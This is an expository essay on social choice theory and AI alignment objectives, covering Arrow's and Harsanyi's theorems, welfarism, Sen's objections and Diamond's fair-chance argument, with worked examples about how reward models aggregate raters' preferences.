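# Can one AI objective represent many people's preferences and still be procedurally fair?

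## The problem, the basic terms and a worked example

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers a very large number of people, with the same default behaviour for all of them. Developers shape that behaviour partly by collecting people's judgments of sample answers and training the system to produce answers that would be rated highly. The people judging the answers disagree with each other, so someone has to choose how to combine their preferences, often into a single number for the system to maximise.

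Social choice theory, a branch of welfare economics with older roots in the mathematics of voting, studies such combinations. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as the study of collective decision procedures, which turn individuals' votes, preferences, judgments or measures of welfare into a collective result. The field developed around electorates, committees and governments. It is less clear how much of it applies to an AI trained on strangers' ratings, and whether a number computed from what people want can also reflect whether the decision process treated them fairly.

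A typical conflict starts with the question "would universal basic income help the us economy?" (A universal basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone, whatever they earn.) For *CoVal*, a dataset from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked a crowd of participants what a good answer to this and many other questions should contain. Some of the resulting criteria for this question call for arguments on both sides, so that users can reach their own conclusion. One calls for neutrality unless the evidence is overwhelming, and another for a clear, one-sided stance.

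No answer can meet all of these criteria, so Hitzig and colleagues offer two scores that trade them off. For each criterion an answer meets, the fuller score multiplies the average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. It then adds up the results and divides by the highest achievable total. A criterion with sixteen raters thus counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. The shorter score keeps at most four popular criteria that do not clash and counts how many the answer meets. The criterion about a one-sided stance on basic income counts only in the fuller score. The ratings do not determine the fourth root or the limit of four, and Hitzig and colleagues do not claim that their method is the best.

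Letting each user choose how a model behaves solves part of the problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes defaults as starting points that users and developers can override. But a user who specifies nothing still gets the default, and the same document contains hard rules that no user can switch off. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) calls a model's defaults "powerful" and concedes that no single default will satisfy everyone. People also have preferences about what an assistant tells others, which their own settings cannot satisfy. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls these nosy preferences; one of its examples is not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb.

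### Preferences, utilities and policies

In social choice theory, a preference is a comparison between two options. A person prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or is indifferent between them. The comparison does not specify why she prefers x or whether x is good for her. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes among the preferences people reveal in their behaviour, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, and their interests. He points out that people sometimes want things that harm them, and that people who have lived in deprivation may have learned to want little.

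An ordinal utility is a number that records only the order of someone's preferences. If she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 100, 2, 1 carry the same information. A cardinal utility also records the size of the gaps. The usual way to measure the gaps is to offer gambles. With tea set at 1 and water at 0, she is asked what chance of tea (with water otherwise) would be exactly as good to her as a sure cup of coffee. If she answers 70%, coffee has a utility of 0.7. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as they do on a thermometer, so the numbers alone don't allow comparisons between people. It is a further assumption that one person's 0.7 matters as much as another's, and economists have argued about it for a century.

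Once outcomes have cardinal utilities, a gamble has an expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it as the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, give an example that shows both the use and the limits of this average. Two children rank the seats of a car in the same order: front, back-right, back-left. One child always rides back-right, while the other alternates between the front and back-left. Suppose the seats are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The first child gets 0.5 on every trip, and the second gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average, but only the second ever sits in front. Caiata and colleagues see this as a reason to measure people's influence separately from their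 utility.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response or action in each situation. Always giving the balanced answer is a policy, and so is tossing a coin to choose between two slanted answers. Language models fit this definition because they normally pick each word at random, using probabilities they compute, so they may answer the same question differently each time.

The objective is the quantity that a system's training maximises. Developers commonly fit a reward model (a learned function that scores each response) to everyone's comparisons at once, then train the policy to produce high-scoring responses.

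A social welfare function takes everyone's utilities and returns one score for the group. It may add the utilities, multiply them, or return only the smallest. In voting theory, and in *Aggregation*, the term instead means a function that takes everyone's rankings and returns a ranking for society. A rule that returns only a winner is called a social choice function. The numerical sense is the relevant one for an AI objective because training requires a number.

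### What "procedurally fair" can mean

Two friends want the one spare ticket to a concert. Neither has a better claim to it, so they toss a coin. The loser gets nothing, but she had the same chance as the winner. This is fairness as a fair chance, which means that people with equal claims to something have an equal probability of getting it, and people with stronger claims have a proportionately higher probability. Research on dividing goods uses the same idea. An algorithm in *Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Few Agents* (2026) ends by picking, with equal probability, one of six ways to divide a set of goods among three people. Averaged over the six, each person receives at least a third of the value she places on the whole set.

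When a family chooses a holiday, nobody has a claim to the seaside in the way that each friend had a claim to the ticket. Each member can instead ask for as much influence over the choice as the others have, for instance one vote each. Equal influence of this kind need not give everyone a fair chance. If three of the five members prefer the mountains every summer, the other two never see the sea, even though their votes count equally. Some people would call this fair and others would not, partly because they disagree about whether equal influence means an equal weight in the count or an equal share of the probability. Caiata and colleagues take the second view.

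Caiata and colleagues also retell a story from the psychologists Lind and Tyler about a woman who went to court over a traffic ticket. The judge dismissed the case, the best result she could have hoped for, but she left angry because the judge never heard what she thought was strong evidence. They use the story to support equal voice, but it seems to fit the idea of a legitimate process better. A defendant expects to put her case, hear reasons and be able to appeal, not to have as much power over the verdict as the judge. For AI, a legitimate process is a way of setting the objective that the people affected can take part in, see the reasons for, contest and revise. Gabriel has a similar idea in mind when he asks how to choose principles for AI without some people simply imposing their views on others.

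A process can have some of these features and still not give people an equal say. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec so that outsiders can inspect and criticise it, and says that public feedback has led to many changes, but its own staff approve the final text.

Each kind of fairness requires different evidence. To check for a fair chance, it is enough to know people's claims and the probabilities in the policy. To check for equal say, we also need to know what each person wants and how the policy responds to it. Legitimacy depends on what happened before training and what people can still do afterwards, so one system could be legitimate while another with an identical policy is not. The question of whether one objective can be procedurally fair therefore needs a separate answer for at least these three kinds of fairness.

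### Scoring outcomes and scoring policies

Some objectives score single outcomes. Each response gets a number, and the value of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If response x scores 5 and response y scores 3, a policy that gives x with probability p and y otherwise is worth

5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p,

which is highest when p is 1. This holds whatever the scores are. An average cannot exceed its largest entry, so no lottery beats the best single response, and a lottery draws level only when the responses it mixes tie for the top score.

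Other objectives score the policy as a whole, and these can favour a lottery. Suppose the ticket is worth 1 to each of the two friends, no ticket is worth 0, and the welfare function is the smaller of their utilities. Scoring each outcome separately and then averaging gives the coin toss a score of 0, because one friend has 0 in either outcome. Computing each friend's expected utility before taking the minimum gives the toss a score of 0.5, because each friend expects 0.5, while giving the ticket to either friend outright still scores 0. Both calculations use the same welfare function and differ only in when they average.

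If the objective is the sum of people's utilities, averaging over the coin toss before adding gives the same result as averaging afterwards. The friends' utilities add up to 1 whoever gets the ticket, and their expected utilities under the coin toss also add up to 1. A developer who maximises total utility can therefore ignore the distinction between outcomes and policies. A developer who wants to reward fair chances has to take it into account, and a standard reward model is poorly suited to this because it gives a response the same score however likely that response was.

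### One hundred people and three answers

Suppose that 100 people rely on one assistant, and that the assistant has three possible answers to the question about basic income. Answer A argues that it would help the economy, answer B argues that it would do harm, and answer C sets out the evidence on both sides. The utilities are invented:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
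| 40 people | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

As in the coffee example, the 0.7 means that everyone finds C exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of their favourite answer and a 30% chance of the answer they like least. Rankings alone would not show this, because all 100 people would still put C second if it were worth only 0.1 to each of them.

The table assumes that a utility of 1 counts the same for everybody, that the developer knows everyone's utilities, that nobody has exaggerated theirs, and that these 100 people are the only ones who matter. Developers of real systems can't rely on any of these assumptions.

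In a variant of the example, answer C does not exist. The 60 still get 1 from A and 0 from B, and the 40 still get 0 from A and 1 from B. Some choices have no middle option. For example, an assistant writing in French has to address its user as *tu* or *vous*.

A fair system might always give A, which most people like best, or always give C, which is nobody's favourite and nobody's last choice. It might also draw lots between A and B, but then someone has to decide whether the odds should be even, because there are two camps, or proportional to the size of each camp. If the system always gives A, it is unclear whether the 40 have a complaint, since the developer counted their wishes at full weight and they lost. It is also unclear whether the fair policy should stay the same if C is removed. The table doesn't show who drew up the list of answers, a choice that may affect the result more than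 anything done with the numbers afterwards.

A developer facing this example has several decisions to make, and the earlier ones limit the later ones. The first is whether the objective may depend only on the utilities people get, a restriction known as welfarism, or also on how the decision was made. The second is whether a fair chance has value in itself, even for the people who lose the draw. The third is whose preferences to include. The table stipulates this, but it is much harder to decide with paid raters and a changing population of users. The developer can then check what the usual pooled training already does with those preferences, since a developer who never picks a rule will be using one anyway. It makes sense to choose a welfare function deliberately, or to ask whether equal say calls for some randomness in the policy, only after these steps.

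The last question in this sequence is who sets the rule and who may revise it, although the answer affects every earlier step. Gabriel doubts that social choice methods alone are enough to decide who has standing, how to measure what people want and how to add it up. Someone has to decide those things before there are any numbers to put in the table.

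## Deciding what the objective may depend on: welfarism and Harsanyi's theorem

A developer could record how people rank the possible answers, how strongly they feel about them, who proposed each answer, and whether anyone consulted the people it affects. Much of social choice theory uses only the first two kinds of information. The case for using more than rankings goes back to 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a sensible ranking for the group. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Arrow imposed these conditions:

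- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The result is a complete ranking without circles. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B (the Pareto principle).
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

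Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all of them. One person's preferences then prevail whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting is not a dictatorship, so it must break one of the conditions. Suppose three people rank three answers. The first prefers A to B to C, the second prefers B to C to A, and the third prefers C to A to B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. The majority preference forms a cycle, so no answer beats both of the others. A reward model cannot reproduce this result because it gives each answer one number, and if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C.

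Voting rules usually get around this by giving up independence, but the many rules that do so can pick different winners. Conitzer and colleagues construct an election with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each pick a different one. C wins the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. A wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places. B wins under ranked pairs, which breaks the circle of majority preferences by ignoring the narrowest majority.

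The other escape is to ask for more than rankings. Here are the same three people with utilities attached:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Third person | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The totals rank B first, then A, then C. No one is a dictator, and the comparison of A with B uses only the utilities of A and B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, but only by 0.1 and 0.3, while the second person prefers B by 1.

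This works only if the numbers are comparable between people. Tripling the third person's numbers would not change her preferences, but C would then win with 3.2. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains when utilities are cardinal but can't be compared across people. Suzumura (2001), in *Welfare Economics Beyond Welfarist-Consequentialism*, traces Arrow's impossibility to the narrow information that economists allow themselves. He considers two remedies, comparing people's welfare and attending to the fairness of the procedure. Most of the literature has used the first.

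### The welfarism theorem

Adding up utilities takes in more information about welfare than Arrow allowed, but still no information about anything else. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, argue that nothing else should count. In their framework every option comes with a list of everyone's utilities and also with other facts, such as whether there are democratic institutions or how hard somebody works. They require three things of a rule that ranks the options:

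- Unlimited domain: the rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of utilities and other facts.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is equally well off under x and y, then x and y are equally good.
- Binary independence: the ranking of x and y depends only on the utilities and other facts attached to x and y.

With at least three options, any rule that meets these conditions is welfarist, meaning that a single ranking of lists of utilities determines every comparison. This is a little surprising, because the independence condition explicitly allows comparisons to depend on facts other than utilities.

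The proof shows how facts other than utilities become irrelevant. Let u and v be two lists of utilities, and let the other facts record whether the developer adopted an option after a vote or by decree.

| Situation | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u, vote | v, decree | anything | anything |
| 2 | u, vote | v, decree | u, decree | v, vote |
| 3 | u, decree | v, vote | u, decree | v, vote |
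| 4 | u, decree | v, vote | anything | anything |

Situations 1 and 2 match on x and y, so by independence x and y have the same ranking in both. In situation 2, x and z give everyone the same utility, and so do y and w. By Pareto indifference each of these pairs ties, so x ranks against y as z ranks against w. Situations 2 and 3 match on z and w, so the ranking of z and w is the same in situation 3. The same ties hold there, so x and y also keep their ranking. Situation 4 matches situation 3 on x and y, so the ranking is the same there too. The ranking of x and y is therefore the same whether x came from a vote and y from a decree or the other way round. Blackorby and colleagues give a longer proof that also covers the case of only three options.

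Pareto indifference excludes procedure most directly. If a vote and a decree would leave everyone equally well off, they are equally good, so the vote has no value in itself. Independence extends this result from ties to comparisons in which people's utilities differ. The extension relies on intermediate situations, which unlimited domain provides by allowing any procedure to be combined with any pattern of utilities. Independence also excludes facts about which other options were available. That seems a real loss, since a complaint about procedure is often about the available options, for instance that the developer never offered a balanced answer.

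Blackorby and colleagues defend the conditions on the intuition that if one option is better than another, it should be better for at least one person. Otherwise we risk making changes that benefit nobody and may harm everybody. They value freedom of expression and a healthy environment for what these add to people's lives. They also concede that their axioms would lose much of their appeal without an account of well-being that covers every aspect of a good life. A paid rater's choice between two sample answers provides far less information than such an account requires.

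Under the theorem, a welfarist objective can still depend on procedure to the extent that people care about it. The woman with the traffic ticket left court angry because the judge had not heard her, so the way he decided made her worse off. If her utility includes this, a dismissal with a hearing gives her different utility from one without, and Pareto indifference does not apply. In practice, the data must also record that people care about procedure. Raters who compare two texts usually do not know how the developer will choose between them, so their ratings cannot reflect that procedure.

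*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) gets almost the same result from slightly weaker conditions. It replaces Pareto indifference with the requirement that if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group must too. Other information, including an AI agent's own judgement, can then break ties between options with equal social welfare, but it cannot outweigh a difference in welfare.

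### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The sum, the product and the minimum of people's utilities are all welfarist, so a developer who accepts welfarism still has to pick a formula. When John Harsanyi wrote *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), criticism from other economists had discredited the idea of measuring people's utilities and adding them up. Abram Bergson had proposed that each person should instead choose a social welfare function of any form, according to their own values. Harsanyi showed that there is much less freedom in choosing the function once the group has to choose between risky prospects.

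Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out his premises. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. (One of these axioms is that adding the same chance of some third prospect to both sides of a comparison does not change which side is better.) The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy the same axioms. And the group respects the Pareto principle for lotteries: it is indifferent when everyone is indifferent, and it prefers one lottery to another when somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. It follows that the group's utility for any lottery p is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

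W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

in which all the weights a₁, …, aₙ are positive.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs little more than coin tosses. In a compressed version, Ann and Bob each have a utility scale from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Let M(r, s) be the group's utility when Ann gets an outcome worth r to her and Bob gets one worth s to him, with M(0, 0) = 0.

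Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann r and Bob s, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives Ann r and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob s. Ann faces the same prospect in both tosses and so does Bob, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. Since the group also evaluates lotteries by their expected utility,

½M(r, s) + ½M(0, 0) = ½M(r, 0) + ½M(0, s),

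and therefore M(r, s) = M(r, 0) + M(0, s).

The remaining step uses the definition of Ann's scale. An outcome worth r to her is exactly as good for her as a lottery that gives her best outcome with probability r and her worst otherwise. If Bob gets 0 either way, the group must be indifferent too, so M(r, 0) = r × M(1, 0). By the same reasoning M(0, s) = s × M(0, 1). The numbers M(1, 0) and M(0, 1) do not depend on r or s. They are the two weights, and

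M(r, s) = M(1, 0) × r + M(0, 1) × s.

Comparing the two tosses shows most of what people dispute about the theorem. In the first toss Ann and Bob win or lose together, and in the second exactly one of them wins. Someone who dislikes unequal results may well prefer the first, but the theorem's premises rule out that preference. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the group's expected utility also cannot account for the value of a fair chance.

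The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. This is false for an assistant with one default answer, because Bob gets whatever Ann gets. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the theorem holds without the assumption, but the algebra is harder and more than one set of weights may fit.

### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises imply that weights exist but do not determine what they are. In the example of 100 people, 60 want answer A, 40 want answer B, and everyone values the balanced answer C at 0.7. If everyone has a weight of 1, A scores 60, B scores 40 and C scores 70. If each of the 40 who want B has a weight of k instead, B scores 40k and C scores 42 + 28k, so C wins for any k between about 0.64 and 3.5. The choice of C is therefore fairly robust to disagreement about the weights. Without C, A wins if k is below 1.5 and B wins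 if k is above 1.5, and the theorem does not determine which is right.

Equal weights alone do not solve this, because doubling Ann's numbers and halving her weight gives the same ranking. Harsanyi later chose units that made the weights equal. Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies this choice, and they regret that he abandoned his earlier view that each observer has their own set of weights. For an AI system, the observer would be whoever writes the objective.

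Harsanyi had another argument, first published in 1953, which does seem to yield equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of society, with that person's tastes. If the observer maximises expected utility, they will rank policies by the average of everyone's utilities. John Rawls and others have doubted that someone who doesn't know who they will be should assign equal probabilities to each possibility, and that someone who has set aside all their own preferences is still a person who can judge. Mongin and Pivato add that a weight of 1/n means little unless something fixes the unit of each person's utility.

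Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the aggregation theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons of different people's well-being, because it adds the group's valuations of what happens to each person. They cite John Broome, who thought that the theorem presupposes such comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey, who thought that it implies them. To get a common scale, they add a separate principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Combined with the theorem, this principle implies the same utility function for everyone, but it makes sense only if we can already tell when one person is as well off as another.

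A developer might avoid the issue by setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, as in the example. But then someone who barely cares which answer appears counts as much as someone who cares a great deal.

Sen, and later John Weymark, raised a different problem. They doubted that the numbers in the sum measure welfare. Suppose that someone prefers a 50% chance of $1,000 to a sure $500. It follows that

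U(1000) − U(500) > U(500) − U(0),

which looks like evidence that the second $500 does more for her than the first. But all we have observed is that she likes this gamble. The cube of U would represent her preferences between lotteries just as accurately, although it would no longer have the expected utility form, and it could reverse the comparison of the gaps. So the axioms alone give us no reason to read U as a measure of how well off she is.

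This could change the answer in the example. The 0.7 for C comes from people's choices between gambles. Suppose those choices partly reflect a dislike of risk, and each person's welfare is the square of their utility. C then gives each person a welfare of 0.49, for a total of 49, while A still gives a total of 60. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights selects C, but a utilitarian who maximizes total welfare would choose A. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same kind of relationship to show that a sum of utilities may amount to prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who has less.

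There are several replies to Sen and Weymark:

- One could argue that people should be neutral towards risks to their own well-being, in which case utility and welfare rise together in a straight line. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this is implausible at first sight. It implies that a fair double-or-quits bet on all your well-being is no worse than keeping what you have. But they note that the theorem, together with impartiality, forces everyone to have the same attitude to such risks, and neutrality has some claim to be the natural one.
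- Broome and Hilary Greaves suggest that there may be no prior fact about how large a difference in well-being is. If so, we are free to define the size of the difference by people's choices between gambles.
- Mongin and Pivato observe that Sen's point is a logical one. It shows that the utilities might not measure welfare, and some critics have wrongly concluded that they do not. Additional axioms can close the gap, and each set of these needs to be judged on its merits.

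The objection is probably more damaging to utilitarians than to developers. A developer who only wants an assistant to respect people's preferences under risk can use the weighted sum without claiming that it measures welfare. But they should not describe the result as the greatest total benefit.

Disagreement about facts seems a more serious problem for AI. Harsanyi assumed that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the same events. Mongin and Pivato present a theorem without this assumption, for two people whose utilities differ but who rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. If their beliefs differ, Harsanyi's other premises cannot all hold for prospects without given probabilities.

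For example, a city is considering a trial of basic income. Ann hopes it will raise employment and is 90% sure that it would. Bob thinks people work too much, hopes it will lower employment, and is 90% sure that it would. Each gains 1 if their hope comes true and loses 1 if it does not, and each also loses 0.1 from the trial itself. Both expect a net gain of 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so both want the trial. But one of them must be disappointed, so an observer who weighs them equally gets a total of 1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.2 whichever way employment moves. The observer must either oppose something that everyone wants or support something that looks bad on any single set of beliefs. People who rate answers about basic income also disagree about what it would do, so some of the agreement in their ratings may be of this kind.

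### Sen's objections to welfarism

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen showed that the Pareto principle, which has so far looked like the safest of the premises, conflicts with even a very modest right to decide one's own affairs. In his example, either a person called Prude reads a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel long banned for obscenity, or a person called Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

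Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Suppose each has the right to decide whether he reads a book. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude reads, and he prefers the former, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. By the same reasoning, Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. These rankings form a cycle, so whichever option we choose, another is better.

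Preferences about what an assistant tells other people can produce the same circle. In this case, a setting that allows sexually explicit fiction replaces the book. A developer who gives each user control over their own setting may be unable to also follow unanimous preferences about everyone's settings.

The rights in the example depend on whose reading is at stake. Utilities do not contain that information, which is why Sen saw the paradox as a reason to look beyond them. *Welfarism, Individual Rights, and Procedural Fairness* (Suzumura, 2011) notes many later attempts to extend the conflict between welfare and rights or to explain it away. One response is to let people trade their rights. Prude might agree to read the book if Lewd would otherwise read it, and both prefer this to Lewd reading it. It is not obvious that this restores the liberal ideal, since Prude reads a book he hates in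 order to keep it from someone else.

Sen broadened the criticism in 1979, arguing that utilities leave out too much. Suppose a rich man could be taxed to help a poor sadist, or the sadist could assault him, and each man's utility would be the same in either case. A welfarist has to judge the tax and the assault equally good. *On Non-Welfarist Social Ordering Functions*, a book chapter that reviews such criticisms from Sen and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, adds that welfarists are neutral about which preferences they satisfy, including offensive and expensive tastes.

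Sen also worried that people at the bottom of an unequal society adjust their desires to what seems achievable. Blackorby and colleagues agree, but respond that welfarists should use a better measure of well-being than desire. That seems right for adapted desires, but it does not help with the sadist, whose enjoyment may be genuine. A developer who filters out raters' pleasure in seeing others demeaned is judging what they take pleasure in, not only how much utility they get.

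### Can an objective value procedure without overriding everyone?

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, object to adding something to the objective because utilities leave it out. They argue that the objective can then rank one option above another that everyone prefers. Suppose that an objective adds up 100 people's utilities and then awards 5 extra points if the developer adopted the answer after a vote, and that nobody's utility depends on whether there was a vote. An answer that gives everyone 0.7 scores 75 if it came from a vote and 70 if it came from a decree. If the decreed answer is improved to give everyone 0.71, it scores 71, which is still below the voted answer's 75, although all 100 people prefer the decreed one.

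The general argument has the same form. If an objective is not welfarist, there must be two states that it scores differently even though each person's utility is the same in both. If everyone in the lower-scoring state then gets a little more of some good that they all want, they all prefer that state to the other. If the objective is continuous in that good, meaning that a small enough change in the amount changes the score only slightly, the state they all prefer can still have the lower score.

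*The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang 2000), a reply to earlier versions of this argument, shows that the Pareto principle alone does not rule out fairness. Its simplest counterexample uses fairness only to break ties between options that a welfarist rule ranks equally, so in the example the vote would matter only when the two totals were exactly equal. A more ambitious one gives people a right to the fairest option, which they lose only if everyone prefers something else. The voted answer would then stand unless all 100 people preferred the decreed one. Rules of this kind are not continuous, because a tiny improvement for everyone can override a large consideration of fairness.

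Kaplow and Shavell found this absurd because the smallest saving in administrative costs could outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that the saving could do so only if everyone agreed to give up their right. This seems a reasonable way to treat a right that belongs to people, but it is awkward for machine learning, where training usually relies on an objective that changes smoothly. A right that lapses only by unanimous consent would also almost never lapse among millions of users. Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, has since proved the result using a different assumption, which prevents small errors from having large effects and so has some appeal for people who estimate utilities from noisy ratings.

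Another reply, from Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), concerns the meaning of welfarism. They accept that the argument holds for a single society with one fixed set of utility functions, but point out that social choice theorists mean something stronger by welfarism, namely that the same welfare function applies whatever people's utility functions are. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) reply that this is correct but irrelevant. Their targets are principles such as "the punishment should fit the crime", which require a society to consider more than utilities when it compares its own options. Defenders of such principles would not be satisfied if each society considered only utilities but the formula varied from one society to another.

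For an AI developer, however, a formula that varies in this way could be useful. Suppose a citizens' assembly sets the weights and the developer then maximises the weighted sum. Once the weights are set, the objective depends only on utilities, and if the weights are all positive it never goes against a unanimous preference. But a different process might have produced different weights, so legitimacy can influence the objective without being a separate term in it. A value placed on a fair draw is harder to include in this way, because it affects how a group compares its own options, and Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies to those comparisons.

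### From Harsanyi's theorem to AI objectives

Some writers on AI alignment treat Harsanyi's theorem as design advice. They argue that a capable AI should satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and should never choose an option when everyone prefers another that is available. By the theorem, such an AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. If its designers add a term for equality, it may choose an option even though everyone prefers an available alternative.

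Suppose the two friends with one concert ticket, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it, could instead each have a voucher worth 0.1. Both would rather toss a coin for the ticket, since each then expects 0.5. A system that scores each outcome by the smaller of the two utilities, and then averages those scores over the possible outcomes, gives the coin toss 0, because one friend always gets nothing, and the vouchers 0.1. It therefore chooses the vouchers, even though both friends prefer the coin toss.

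Berdoz and Wattenhofer adopt an objective that can have this problem. They call an agent aligned if it always maximises expected total future social welfare, with later welfare discounted. They allow a family of formulas for social welfare, ranging from the minimum through the average to the maximum, and compute the welfare of each outcome before taking expectations. Their conditions include a Pareto principle for outcomes but not one for lotteries. If we add a Pareto principle for lotteries and accept Harsanyi's other premises, only the average remains.

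The advice depends on those premises. It assumes a fixed list of people, although Harsanyi's theorem has extensions to changing populations, and it assumes that people share the same beliefs. It also leaves the weights unspecified, and they would decide many of the choices that people dispute. Developers often adopt the premise about the group's own preferences without noticing. A developer who scores each response and trains a policy for the highest average score has already made the system an expected utility maximiser, apart from any penalties that keep the training stable. If they also want to respect unanimous preferences between lotteries, Harsanyi's argument leaves them with a weighted sum of people's utilities. A developer who scores whole policies has not yet accepted the premise about the group's preferences, and can still ask whether the chances that a policy gives people matter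 in themselves.

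## Deciding whether fair chances count: Diamond's objection and the ways to meet it

Harsanyi's premises lead to a weighted sum of utilities, and such a sum does not register how evenly a policy spreads people's chances. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a two-page comment on Harsanyi's article of almost the same name, used a tiny example to argue that chances matter. Call the two friends with one concert ticket Ann and Bob. They can toss a fair coin, or the ticket can simply go to Ann:

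| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for the ticket | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |

The total is 1 in every cell, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either option. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". Mongin and Pivato note that the economist Robert Strotz had already used the same or a very similar example in 1958. They add Sen's point that the objection assumes Ann with the ticket is exactly as well off as Bob with the ticket. Adding up utilities requires comparing only people's gains and losses, not their levels of well-being.

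Other formulas have the same problem as the sum if they judge one result at a time. If the coin lands heads, the toss and the gift give the same result. If it lands tails, they give the ticket to different friends, and a formula that treats the friends alike ranks those results equally. So the toss is no better than the gift whichever way the coin lands. Most theories of rational choice accept statewise dominance, the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it is at least as good however things turn out. Anyone who agrees with Diamond has to reject that principle for groups or describe the results differently.

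Diamond's objection conflicts with Harsanyi's independence axiom, under which replacing part of a lottery with something equally good doesn't change the lottery's value. If giving the ticket to Ann and giving it to Bob are equally good, we can start with Ann getting it for certain and replace half of her chance with a chance for Bob. The result is the coin toss, so by independence the coin toss is no better than giving the ticket to Ann.

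### What this means for a system that maximises reward

No lottery beat the best response in the earlier example with scores of 5 and 3, and the same is true of any objective that averages outcome scores. If outcome xᵢ has score r(xᵢ) and probability pᵢ, and r* is the highest score, then

p₁r(x₁) + … + pₙr(xₙ) ≤ p₁r* + … + pₙr* = r*,

and the two sides are equal only if every outcome that can occur scores r*.

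So no scores for "Ann has the ticket" and "Bob has the ticket" can rank the toss above both outcomes. If the scores differ, even by a thousandth, the best policy gives the ticket to the same person every time. If they tie, every probability of choosing Ann is equally good, so the toss is no better than always choosing her or choosing her 99 times in 100.

A trained language model may still vary its answers when several score the same, but the odds then come from the original model rather than the objective. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Under the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If *tu* and *vous* score the same and the original model chose *tu* 80% of the time, the trained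 model will too. That figure reflects the text the original model learned from, not how many users prefer *tu* or what any of them is entitled to.

A lottery can score highest if the act of holding it has its own score. For example, an assistant might call a random number generator, show the result and act on it, and a reward model could rate that sequence above an arbitrary choice. The system would then choose with certainty to hold a lottery, and the inequality above would still hold. The main dispute about how to answer Diamond is also over whether this solves the problem or just relabels it.

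### Harsanyi's replies

In a 1975 reply to Diamond, Harsanyi argued that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality, and that someone who chooses for a group should meet the same standards as someone who chooses for herself. Mongin and Pivato agree with Sen that this begs the question, since Diamond's example is a way of testing whether expected utility theory is the right standard for a group.

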